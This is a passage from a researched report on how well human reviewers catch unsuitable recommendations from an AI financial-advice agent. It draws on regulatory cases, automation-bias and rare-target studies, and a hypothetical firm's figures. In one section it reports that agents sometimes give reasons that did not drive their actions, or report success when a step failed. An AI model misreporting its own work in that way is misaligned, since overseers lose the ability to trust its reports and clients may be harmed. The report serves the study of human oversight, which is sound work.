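| Third phase, 154 files | 48% | 29% | 23% |
| Fourth phase, 377 files | 55% | 17% | 28% |
| British Steel members, 192 files | 21% | 47% | 32% |

For comparison, the FCA's *Our work on Defined Benefit Pension Transfers* cites an earlier review in which about 90 percent of ordinary pensions advice was suitable.

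In the files counted in the last column, the adviser had not recorded something essential, most often what the client expected to earn and spend in retirement. Some of that advice may have suited the client, but nobody could have known, so a careful checker would have sent the file back. On that view, 45 percent of the files in the fourth phase and 79 percent of the British Steel files should not have passed.

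The best-known failure involved British Steel's pension scheme, whose members had to decide in 2017 what to do with their pensions. Almost 8,000 of them transferred out after taking advice, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the British Steel pension scheme* (2022). The FCA later estimated that the advice was unsuitable for 46 percent of them, which would be about 3,700 people. The Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner's *Summary of the Final Report* repeats that figure and adds that the compensation scheme has not returned steelworkers to the position they would have been in if they had stayed in the pension scheme.

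The rule allows the specialist to give the advice herself, with no second person involved, and the published figures don't separate those cases from the ones in which a specialist checked a colleague's work. The figures therefore don't show that a compulsory expert check let nearly half of these bad transfers through.

Some small firms had hardly anyone to check advice. In its final notice on Denis Lee Morgan, the FCA (2023) called the transfer specialist's second-level check "an important protection mechanism and safeguard". Morgan was the adviser on 19 of the 20 files in the FCA's representative sample of his firm's transfers. He also signed off advice as a specialist. In a separate case, the FCA (2023) found that Geoffrey Armin was his firm's only specialist, its only adviser on transfers and its compliance officer. According to an FCA (2024) notice, William Hofstetter was responsible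 for compliance at a Huddersfield firm but was not a qualified transfer specialist.

Fees also gave firms a reason to approve transfers. Morgan's firm, Pembrokeshire Mortgage Centre, advised 420 people, told 93 percent of them to transfer and earned over £2 million in fees, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA fines brokerage £2.4m over unsuitable advice*. Many firms in this market charged only if the client went ahead, so they lost the fee if a specialist refused the transfer. The regulator restricted this way of charging in October 2020.

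Even well-meaning specialists often lacked the facts. The FCA found that many firms took on clients from other advisers and, in some cases, received too little information about their needs. Some recommended a transfer without knowing where the money would go next. Many had also taken on far more transfers without enough specialists or compliance staff to handle them.

In other files, anyone who looked for the decisive fact could have found it and seen that the advice was wrong. An outside reviewer identified 108 British Steel clients whom Lighthouse Advisory Services had advised unsuitably. In 73 of those cases, the client relied on the income from the pension or would come to rely on it (FCA, 2023). That reliance is the same sort of fact as the savings client's plan to help her daughter.

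The FCA's reviews contain no count of transfers that specialists stopped. Their samples consisted mainly of advice to transfer, so clients whom a specialist talked out of transferring would rarely appear in them.

### MetLife's annuity replacements

Principals at American brokers must approve replacements of one variable annuity with another. In a rare case, both their approval rate and the error rate are known. FINRA fined MetLife Securities $20 million in 2016 and ordered it to pay customers another $5 million over replacements made between 2009 and 2014.

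The firm's principals approved 35,500 replacement applications in that period. From a random sample, FINRA estimated that 72 percent of them misstated or left out at least one important fact about the costs and guarantees of the annuity the client already had. Every error made the replacement look better than it was. Some applications claimed that the old annuity cost more than the new one when it cost less, and others did not mention that the client would lose a guaranteed income or a death benefit.

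The principals approved 99.79 percent of the applications they received, so they turned down only about 75 in six years. Roughly 25,600 of the approved applications were inaccurate. Even if all 75 refusals were of inaccurate applications,

share of inaccurate applications refused = 75 ÷ (75 + 25,600) ≈ 0.3 percent

This may understate what the principals caught. FINRA's figure is for applications they "ultimately" approved, so it could include some that a principal sent back and approved after corrections. It also counts inaccurate applications, not unsuitable ones, and a client may have had a good reason to switch despite a misleading comparison. MetLife settled without admitting or denying the findings.

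An approval rate near 100 percent is damning when the error rate is 72 percent. The approval rate alone would not show a problem, because a principal who receives only sound applications should approve them all.

FINRA also found that the principals did not consider the relative costs and guarantees of the two annuities, and that the firm had not reasonably trained them or its brokers on the feature it sold most. A principal would have had to look up the old contract to find most of these errors, because an application can be complete and internally consistent and still describe that contract wrongly. The savings client's letter similarly agreed with a faulty summary. The principals also worked for the firm, which earned at least $152 million in commission from the replacements.

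FINRA's case covers only one firm, which FINRA had reason to investigate. The case is strong evidence that compulsory approval can fail almost completely, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### What Australian firms' own auditors missed

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) has come closest to measuring a catch rate, because it compared two judgements of the same files. For *Financial advice* (2017), it chose ten advice firms owned by Australia's five largest banking and financial groups and had 160 client files reassessed after the firms' own auditors had assessed them. ASIC analysts reviewed 70 of the files and an outside consultant reviewed the other 90, and a colleague checked each assessment for consistency. The reviewers asked whether each file showed that the adviser had acted in the client's best interests, given appropriate advice and put the client's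 interests first.

The regulator's assessors judged 29 files compliant, and the firms' auditors had passed all 29. In the other 131, the auditors never identified everything the assessors did, so the number of bad files they caught depends on what counts as a catch.

| What counts as a catch | Files caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor recorded that the file broke the rules | 19 of 131 | 15% |
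| The auditor recommended corrective action where it was needed | 79 of 127 | 62% |
| The auditor recorded a breach or commented on some problem | 91 of 131 | 69% |

Review at the invented firm would miss about 13, 6 or 5 of the 15 unsuitable drafts a day at these rates. The middle rate is probably the closest to returning a file, since the auditor at least wanted something done, but ASIC thought many of the auditors' recommendations were inadequate for the problem. A firm that reports a catch rate without defining it could choose any of the three.

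The auditors did not object to any of the 29 files that the regulator considered sound. That is too few files for a precise estimate, but it suggests that the auditors erred by being lenient. The invented firm's reviewers, by contrast, send back 13 percent of sound drafts.

The auditors did better in audits that the regulator, ASIC, had ordered than in routine ones. Half the files came from each type. Among the files that ASIC found to break the rules, the auditors had missed every problem in 37 percent of the routine cases and 23 percent of the ordered ones. The two groups contained different files, so something other than the regulator's attention may explain the difference. If that attention did cause it, the same people with the same training could catch more than they normally did, and a firm that tests its reviewers only when they know about it will overestimate how much they catch.

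These audits took place after the advice had been given. Auditors may be more reluctant to call advice wrong once a client has acted on it than reviewers who see it before it is sent. Most of the firms' audit questionnaires also had no direct question about whether the advice was appropriate. Some auditors told advisers to amend files to make them compliant, and eight of the ten firms did not normally keep a copy of the file as the auditor had read it, so those firms usually can't find out later what their auditors missed.

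*Unravelled ASIC's report on financial advice* (2017), by the Australian law firm Allens, objects to the regulator's view that a reasonable adviser must believe the advice will probably leave the customer better off, and calls it doubtful that the law requires this. If the test was too strict, some of the 131 files weren't bad and the auditors did better than the regulator's results suggest.

A file can also break the rules without harming the client. The regulator drew no conclusions about harm in 2017, but ASIC's *Financial advice* (2018) assessed it in files from the same five groups. In 75 percent of those files, advisers had not shown that they met their duties, and in 10 percent the client was clearly likely to end up significantly worse off. If the 2017 files were similar, the auditors could have caught anywhere from nearly none to nearly all of the most harmful advice.

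The 2018 review also shows that the groups had a strong interest in recommending their own products, which made up 21 percent of their approved product lists but received 68 percent of the money that clients invested on advice. The auditors who decided whether such advice was acceptable worked within the same groups.

### Advice that Australian firms checked before the client saw it

ASIC's *Review of SMSF establishment advice* (2025) is a closer match for full review because it covers checks made before the advice went out. The advice was to set up a self-managed super fund, a private pension fund run by its members. These funds don't suit everyone, because members take on legal responsibilities and lose some of the protections of an ordinary fund.

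The regulator used signs of risk to pick 100 client files, and found that 47 of them had records of "pre-vetting", a check before the client received the advice.

| Files | Did not show compliance | Significant concern about harm to the client |
|---|---|---|
| 47 with a record of pre-vetting | 33 (70%) | 13 (28%) |
| 53 without such a record | 29 (55%) | 14 (26%) |
| All 100 | 62 | 27 |

The vetted files were no better than the rest, and they were worse on compliance, but vetting may not have been the cause. The vetted files may have started out weaker, because nine of the twelve firms whose policies the regulator examined had a pre-vetting process for advisers new to the firm, and some firms vetted certain riskier kinds of advice. Firms may also have vetted some of the other 53 files without keeping a record. Drafts that vetters stopped for good never reached clients, so the sample could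 not include them. Still, someone approved 13 files in which the regulator later saw a serious risk to the client. ASIC's *Financial advice update* (2026) repeats its verdict that pre-vetting was often ineffective.

Eight of the twelve firms had policies to pre-vet all advice, all advice on these funds, or all such advice that involved borrowing. At three of the eight, ASIC could not see that this had been done. A supervisor who read only the policies would have believed that full review was in place.

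The review suggests what a useful check would cover. ASIC publishes a list of points to consider before recommending such a fund, such as whether the client has the time and skill to run it and what it would cost compared with their existing arrangements. The adviser had adequately considered these points in 35 of the 38 compliant files and in none of the 27 that raised serious concern. A vetter who worked through the list would have had grounds to stop all 27. Advisers generally did better at firms whose policies covered the list, though this may be because better-run firms had both better policies and better advisers.

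In 24 of the 27 most worrying files, the adviser had failed to put the client's interests ahead of their own, the firm's or an associate's. ASIC attributed this mostly to the pursuit of revenue or to the firm's business model. An AI agent earns no commission, so replacing advisers with one may remove one source of bad advice. But the firm still profits when a client buys, and the reviewer works for the firm.

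As a remedy, ASIC told firms to make each check more detailed and to choose files for pre-vetting based on risk, rather than to check more files. This is closer to partial review than to full review.

### Whether regulators only looked at the worst advice

The industry usually replies that regulators find bad advice because they look for it. Peter Burgess, who heads the trade body for self-managed super funds, pointed out in Professional Planner's *ASIC’s SMSF review highlights serious BID issues* (2025) that the regulator had used "a targeted, risk-based sample". Regulators also acknowledge that their samples are selective. The FCA's *Key findings on our recent work on pension transfer advice* reports that less than half of the advice from 18 firms was suitable, but warns that the results are not representative.

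These figures are a poor guide to the failure rate of financial advice in general, since 90 percent of ordinary British pensions advice was suitable.

Failure rates in random samples have not been much lower, however. For *SMSF advice needs significant improvement* (2018), ASIC picked 250 files at random and found that 91 percent did not comply, although some failures involved only process or record-keeping. In the 2017 review of auditors, it chose half the advisers at random from those with no known history of problems. Their files broke the rules about as often as those of the other advisers, who included some with a record of compliance concerns. FINRA's 72 percent also came from a random sample, though from a firm already in trouble.

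Regulators' selection of risky files also matters less for judging the checkers than for judging the advice, because a specialist or vetter should be most alert when a file is risky. But regulators also tend to visit firms where something seems to have gone wrong, and they have little reason to visit a firm whose reviewers stop most bad advice. The published cases are therefore likely to make checking look worse than it is on average, though nobody can calculate from them by how much.

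The more serious problem for a firm with an AI agent is that the agent's errors have different causes from the bad advice in these cases. Much of that advice made money for the person who gave it, and the person checking it often stood to gain too. An agent that leaves a sentence out of meeting notes has no motive, and a reviewer has no particular reason to protect it. That could make agents' errors easier to catch than misconduct. But a principal who knows which brokers push annuities has a warning that the agent's reviewers do not get.

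### How often language models give unsuitable advice

The invented firm's other untested assumption is that 5 percent of its agent's drafts are unsuitable. Researchers have tested language models as financial advisers, with mixed results.

Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, asked 32 models to propose portfolios for 64 invented investors who differed in risk tolerance, home country, experience and other traits. The models could generally give suitable advice that reflected these differences. Larger models adapted their portfolios to the investor better than smaller ones.

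In *Biased Echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) measured five kinds of risk in portfolios that language models recommended, including concentration in one country or industry, chasing recent trends and high costs. The models' advice increased all five, and better instructions only partly corrected this.

Both findings can be true, because a model can give a cautious client fewer shares than a bold one, as it should, and still put too many of those shares in one country. A reviewer who compares the letter with the risk questionnaire would pass that portfolio, but the fault would be much plainer to someone who compared a few hundred portfolios.

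AI advisers can also make mistakes in conversation with clients. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi et al., 2025), 64 people discussed investments with an adviser built on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. It was often as good as a human adviser at finding out what people wanted, but it struggled when their wishes conflicted, and if it misunderstood them, it could steer them towards unsuitable investments. The participants were poor judges of the advice, and they preferred an adviser with an outgoing personality even though its advice was worse. They were playing the part of clients, and a qualified reviewer would presumably do better, but their reaction is a reason not to rely on the client as a second check.

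The British consumer group Which? (2025) put 40 questions about money, law, health and other matters to six widely used AI tools and had experts score the answers. The scores ran from 55 percent for Meta AI to 71 percent for Perplexity, with ChatGPT at 64. One question asked how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000, a deliberate mistake, since the limit on these tax-free accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the mistake and gave answers that could have led someone to break the tax rules. Almost any British adviser would catch this at once, so full review handles this kind of error well.

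None of these four studies measures what share of recommendations would fail a suitability check for a real client, so none can replace the 5 percent figure. The models they tested are also at least a year old, and suppliers have since released much stronger ones, which probably make fewer mistakes like the ISA one. But most of the tests gave the model the client's details in a neat form, while an agent in an advice firm has to collect them from notes, databases and questionnaires. The savings client's recommendation went wrong at that stage.

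### Professionals overseeing biased AI advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a Joint Research Centre experiment that tested whether qualified people notice when an AI system's advice is bad. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with the help of AI recommendations. Some recommendations came from a system the researchers had programmed to be fair, and some from a generic system that discriminated.

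The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system led to less gender bias in the final choices, although the participants' own biases still affected those choices. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and said they needed guidance on when to override the AI.

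They did override some recommendations, but no more often when the advice came from the bad system than when it came from the good one. If the invented firm's reviewers returned 15 percent of drafts at random, they would still send back 45 a day, as they do now, but only about 2 of those would be unsuitable, and 13 unsuitable drafts would reach clients. A reviewer helps only to the extent that she returns unsuitable drafts more often than sound ones, so a catch rate means little without the false-return rate.

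The experiment may be too pessimistic a guide to suitability review. Discrimination is hard to see in a single decision, because there is often a plausible reason to prefer one applicant, so it becomes clear only across many decisions. In a suitability review, a fact such as a client's need for her money in eighteen months is recorded in her file, where the reviewer can find it. The experiment's result probably does apply to an agent that steadily favours one company's funds, since that bias is also hard to see in a single file. The experiment also took place outside the participants' normal work, so no rejected applicant could complain and nobody would lose their savings.

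## Why reviewers miss errors

The savings client's reviewer can open the meeting notes with one click and has twenty minutes to read them, but she may still approve the share fund. Researchers have studied how radiologists, recruiters, factory inspectors and people who check identity cards make this kind of mistake. None of the main experiments tested a suitability review, so they are more useful for explaining why reviewers miss errors than for predicting how many a particular firm's reviewers will miss.

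### Trust in a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded breast scans after seeing a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. They chose the correct grade about 80 percent of the time when the suggested one was right, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right about 46 percent of the time and the least experienced about 20 percent. The suggested grades didn't come from a real AI system, so the result doesn't go out of date as AI improves.

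A reviewer at an advice firm usually reads the agent's conclusion first. After reading that a share fund suits a client with a medium tolerance for loss, she may look for reasons to agree instead of asking what she would have recommended.

A better system may also make people check less. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international skills survey, so each applicant had a real test score to compare with the recruiter's decision. Some recruiters worked alone, while others had recommendations from an algorithm that was right about 75 percent, about 85 percent or 100 percent of the time. They knew how accurate their algorithm was and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

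Recruiters with the 85 percent algorithm spent less time on each application than those with the 75 percent one, and followed its advice more often. They were also less accurate, but the difference was statistically significant only when Dell'Acqua accounted for their confidence in each decision.

Collins (2024) reads the same results differently in *Human-AI collaboration*. He calculates from the published regressions that recruiters were right 72.3 percent of the time working alone, 75.4 percent with the weaker algorithm and 74.4 percent with the better one. The last group would have scored 85 percent if they had always followed the algorithm's advice. They must therefore have overruled good advice far more often than bad advice, which is hard to explain by inattention alone. Collins also notes that the two groups read differently worded descriptions of their algorithms, and that the wording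 may have caused the difference.

Both interpretations can be partly right. A reviewer can spend too little time on most files and still send back the wrong ones, much as the professionals in the lending and hiring experiment did. The algorithms in the recruiting experiment are now outdated. They predicted a test score and gave a yes or no, while an agent writes a fluent letter with reasons, which probably makes its mistakes harder to spot.

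Dell'Acqua's mathematical model explains why careful people might check less. Checking takes effort, so a person checks only if the chance that the machine is wrong is greater than the ratio of that effort to the value of a correct decision. If the effort of checking a file equals a tenth of what a reviewer gains from being right, she will check only files that she thinks have more than a 10 percent chance of being unsuitable. At the invented firm, where 5 percent of drafts are unsuitable, she would approve most of them unchecked. In the model, errors get through when the machine is good but imperfect, because people check everything a useless machine produces and a perfect machine makes no errors.

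### Why a better agent can lower the catch rate

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner started this line of research with *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), an experiment in which volunteers looked for particular objects in a long series of pictures. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

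The best test with professionals took place in an American hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, so that only about 1 percent of the scans they read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in one session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12 percent. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic. The two settings differed in more than the share of scans showing cancer, but the radiologists seem unlikely to have tried less hard with apparently real patients.

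Checking identity cards is closer to reading advice files, because the checker compares two records. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, showed people 100 pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. People accepted a larger share of the fakes when 10 percent of the cards were fake than when half were. The 24 professionals in the first experiment did this, as did the 54 untrained participants.

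Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people could tell them from everything else about as well as before, but they needed more evidence to report one. In most of the studies, targets appeared 2 to 5 percent of the time, close to the invented firm's 5 percent. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect is probably somewhat exaggerated.

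The invented firm's figures show what this could mean for an advice firm. Suppose each file makes the reviewer more or less suspicious, and she returns it if her suspicion passes a threshold. Unsuitable files make her more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. If suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, her results show how far apart their averages are:

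separation = z(catch rate) − z(false-return rate) = z(0.60) − z(0.126) = 0.25 + 1.14 ≈ 1.4

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations. The threshold that does the least total harm depends on how common errors are and how much each kind of mistake costs. She should return a file when

probability of this much suspicion if unsuitable ÷ probability if sound > (sound drafts ÷ unsuitable drafts) × (cost of a false return ÷ cost of an escaped error)

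The invented firm has 19 sound drafts for each unsuitable one. Its reviewers' results are consistent with treating a missed unsuitable draft as about ten times as bad as a sound draft returned by mistake. If a better agent reduced the number of unsuitable drafts from 15 a day to 3, there would be 99 sound drafts for each unsuitable one. A reviewer with the same priorities should then need about five times as much evidence to return a draft.

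| 300 drafts a day | Present agent | Better agent, old threshold | Better agent, adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable drafts | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 60% | 18% |
| Escaped errors | 6 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| False returns | 36 | 38 | 3 |

The catch rate falls from 60 to 18 percent, although the reviewer is as skilled and conscientious as before. She has adjusted to an agent whose odd-looking drafts are now usually sound. Real reviewers would probably adjust less, as the radiologists did. Clients are still better off with the new agent, but a firm that assumed the catch rate would stay at 60 percent would expect only about half as many escaped errors as it got.

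The ten-to-one ratio is also open to question. The savings client could lose $8,000, while rechecking and correcting a sound file might cost the firm $50. If many errors are that serious, the reviewers should return far more files than they do, however good the agent is.

The errors a better agent still makes may also be harder to catch. It will probably stop making obvious mistakes, such as misstating a tax allowance, before it stops overlooking remarks in meeting notes. If unsuitable drafts fell only from 15 to 10 a day while the catch rate fell below 40 percent, more errors would reach clients than before. The change in threshold alone would lower the catch rate only to about 48 percent, but harder errors could account for the rest of the drop.

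Some kinds of error are much rarer than others, which may make them easier to miss. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches in a game where players had to spot illegal items. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If one client in 2,000 is about to move abroad and the agent ignores the move, a reviewer who reads 15 new files a day will see that error about twice a year.

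The rarity of errors may matter less in financial advice because reviewers seldom find out whether an approval was correct. Caruso and colleagues found that rarity had a stronger effect in studies that told people after every search whether they had been right. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin images, the effect appeared only with such feedback.

Without feedback, people may instead become stricter as problems become rarer. Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked participants to reject unethical research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants began to reject ones they would have accepted earlier. Reviewers who behaved like this would return sound drafts more often as the agent improved. A firm therefore can't assume either that its catch rate will hold up when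 the agent improves or that it will fall.

### Tiredness, boredom and hurry

Research on long periods of watching began with radar operators in the Second World War. For *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 15 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

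A file stays on the screen until the reviewer decides, which makes her job easier in one respect, but her mind can still wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls, with no time limit. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. This rarity effect appeared even though participants got no feedback, so a lack of feedback does not reliably prevent it.

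This suggests that a reviewer may not notice the problem at all, rather than becoming suspicious and approving the file anyway because her threshold has changed. After reading ten files in a row with no errors, she may read the sentence about the daughter's flat without connecting it to the recommendation. Her record would be the same in both cases, so the firm could not tell from it whether she needed a break or a different standard.

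Hurry has a more direct effect. In the pilot study *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies*, Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) had five radiologists read abdominal scans at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. The rate of major misses rose from 10 to about 27 percent. Five people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that it was reasonable to assume earlier that halving review time at the invented firm would cut the catch rate from 60 to 40 percent.

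People who are short of time also give up sooner. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading theory of visual search in which a person has one threshold for calling something a target and another for deciding when to stop looking. A reviewer who opens the letter first, then the questionnaire and then the meeting notes will probably skip or skim the notes when she is rushed, and in the savings client's file the notes are the most useful document.

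Quality engineers often assume that human inspectors in factories find about 80 percent of defects, so even inspecting every item lets roughly one defective item in five through. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015) tested 82 inspectors of parts for American nuclear weapons. They rejected 85 percent of the defective parts, but also 35 percent of the good ones.

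That is far above the invented firm's 60 percent, but the inspectors were no better than the firm's reviewers at telling good from bad. The same calculation as before gives a separation of about 1.4 for both groups, and the inspectors' figure is higher because they rejected more of what they inspected. If the firm's reviewers returned 35 percent of sound drafts, they would catch about 84 percent of the unsuitable ones and send back about 100 sound drafts a day. The extra returns would bring the total to about 480 reviews a day, well beyond the reviewers' capacity of 360.

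### Relying on the agent's own account

Suppose the errors in 5 of the hypothetical firm's 15 unsuitable drafts each day can be found only by checking the meeting notes. Reviewers who saw only the agent's letter and summary could catch at most 10 of the 15, or 67 percent, however alert they were. That is below the 87 percent needed to meet the board's limit.

Giving reviewers the notes does not ensure that they read them. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. The gauges were accurate and in plain view of all the students, and some students also had a computerised aid that usually told them when something needed attention. Students with the aid noticed 59 percent of the events it failed to mention, while students without it noticed 97 percent of the same events.

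The aid was far simpler than an AI agent but, like the savings client's agent, it failed by leaving something out. A reviewer can check a false statement, but to find an omission she has to search without knowing what is missing, and a well-organised summary makes that search seem unnecessary.

An agent's description of its own work may also be wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that agents sometimes give reasons that did not drive their actions, or report success when a step has failed. When one model condenses the notes and another chooses the fund, the second can truthfully report that it considered every fact it received, even if the first left something out.

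The best recent evidence on how people oversee agents comes from software developers. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of whom used agents every day. The developers found it hard to review code they had not written, and some took shortcuts, such as treating code as correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues add that experienced developers also treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A reviewer in an advice firm would take a similar shortcut by treating a file as suitable because the fund is on the approved list and the level of risk matches the questionnaire.

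Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the interviewers' company. Interviews also can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. But the developers were experienced and understood the technology, and Dhanorkar and colleagues expect others to find oversight harder.

The developers also did much of their oversight before there was a result to review. They restricted what the agent could do, agreed a plan with it and watched it run, and they also checked the result. The invented firm's reviewers only check the result. A developer who helped write the plan already has some idea of what the result should contain.

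Mitchell and colleagues also warn of approval fatigue, in which people who are constantly asked for permission stop paying attention to the requests. This is a common complaint about coding agents, which can ask for approval many times an hour. A reviewer with 20 minutes for each file faces less of this pressure, but she would face more if the firm asked her to approve every step the agent took as well as the final recommendation.

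### When qualified people disagree

Two competent advisers can disagree about whether a recommendation is suitable, whereas a cancer is either present or absent. Putting all the savings client's money in shares is plainly wrong, but whether a 61-year-old with no plans for her money should hold 40 or 60 percent in shares is a matter of judgement.

Financial professionals can disagree widely about the same case. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes a test at an insurance company in which underwriters independently priced the same cases. The typical difference between two underwriters was 55 percent of their average price, while the company's executives had expected about 10 percent. Pricing insurance differs from judging whether financial advice is suitable, but both involve weighing a client's circumstances without a known correct answer.

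Advisers' own tastes also influence what they recommend. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017), a study of Canadian households, found that an adviser's own portfolio was a good predictor of the client's, even after controlling for the client's characteristics. A reviewer who holds mostly shares may see nothing odd in a file that a more cautious colleague would return.

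When qualified reviewers disagree about what counts as unsuitable advice, some let through drafts that others would stop. They may also approve a doubtful draft because they can't say for certain that it is wrong. Disagreement also makes the catch rate harder to interpret. Suppose one assessor marks 15 of the day's drafts as unsuitable, and an equally qualified assessor agrees about only 10 of them. Measured against the first assessor's judgments, a reviewer who judged every file as the second did would have a catch rate of 67 percent, despite making no mistakes by the second assessor's standard. The dispute over the Australian regulator's audit of advice files was partly a disagreement of this kind.

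### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse than whichever of the two did better alone. This shortfall tended to occur in tasks that involved making a decision, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

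This seems to be bad news for full review, because the agent being reviewed is usually right. Many such experiments measure how often the final verdict is right, and by that measure the invented firm would do better without its reviewers. They reach the right verdict on 258 of the 300 drafts, or 86 percent. Someone who approved every draft would be right about 285 of them, or 95 percent, but would catch no errors.

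The share of correct verdicts gives equal weight to returning a sound draft and missing an error. But wrongly returning a draft only causes a delay, as long as the next reader can approve it, whereas a recruiter who wrongly rejects an applicant has made a final decision. Full review can therefore reduce harm to clients even when it lowers the share of correct verdicts. If the adviser changes a sound recommendation just to get it past the reviewer, though, the reviewer's mistake is much more like the recruiter's.

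The experiments are also old for this field, and they mostly tested systems that classify or predict. The 2026 work on overseeing agents consists largely of interviews and arguments, so there is no comparable estimate for agents yet. The finding about relative strengths may hold for longer than the averages. It suggests that review helps most where the reviewer is better than the agent at something or knows something it does not. An adviser who attended the savings client's meeting has such an advantage, as does a reviewer who reads the notes, but neither is likely to add up fund fees more accurately than the agent.

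Other results support review under the right conditions. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, more experienced recruiters did better than less experienced ones with the weaker algorithm because they were more likely to think for themselves, but the same habit made them do worse with the perfect one. The radiologists who missed 30 percent of cancers in the clinic found most of them when they expected to see many, so they had the skill to detect them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that people motivated by the task itself were less likely to miss rare targets.

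### Benefits that do not depend on catching errors

Checking can also prevent errors by changing how people behave beforehand. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. The government told some villages that auditors would certainly examine their project, while the others faced the usual chance of about 4 percent. Missing spending, the gap between what villages reported spending and what engineers estimated the roads had cost, was about 8 percentage points lower in the villages told to expect an audit.

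Full review cannot deter an AI agent in this way, but it may affect the people around it. Staff who choose the approved funds or write the agent's instructions may take more care because they know a colleague will see the results in every file. But an adviser may enter the client's details less carefully if they know somebody else will check the draft. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger in an advice firm.

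Review can also teach people how the agent fails. In the recruiting experiment, people with the weaker algorithm learned to work with it better and improved their results. A reviewer who finds one recommendation that ignores a planned house purchase will probably check later ones for the same mistake. Reviewers can learn this way only from mistakes they notice, so they learn less from a very good agent.

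Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI weakens the skills that oversight needs. They draw on Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get for the moments when they must take over. The invented firm's reviewers read advice all day but never write any, and after a few years some may struggle to say what they would have recommended without the agent's draft. Much of the evidence for this loss of skill comes from people who used AI to do their own work, such as writing essays. Checking 15 files a day against the original notes may preserve more skill than using AI in that way, but a reviewer who reads only the agent's letters gets little practice at working out what a client needs.

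## How to set up the review and test that it works

Reviewers often miss errors they could recognise, because they read the agent's conclusion first, work in a hurry or never open the client's own records. A firm can change those conditions, and the steps below are in the order it would take them. Experiments support some steps indirectly, while others are only recommended practice. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure in an advice firm.

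### Choose reviewers who can refuse

Each reviewer should be qualified to give the advice she checks, but expertise alone is not enough. In the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions misled experienced radiologists less often than beginners. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that experience did not remove the effect.

A reviewer also needs the authority to return a file without the adviser's consent, and her pay should not depend on how many files she approves. Reid and colleagues would let reviewers stop an agent, pause its work or switch to manual handling. Suppose a reviewer finds four letters in one morning that each ignore a client's planned house purchase. Returning them protects those clients, but the agent may be making the same mistake in other reviewers' files, so she should be able to halt similar cases until an engineer has investigated.

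Reid and colleagues also suggest keeping some cases for people to handle, so they don't lose the skill. At the invented firm, each reviewer could write one recommendation a week from the client's records and then compare it with the agent's. Reid and colleagues report no trials of any of this advice about authority and practice.

### Show the client's records before the recommendation

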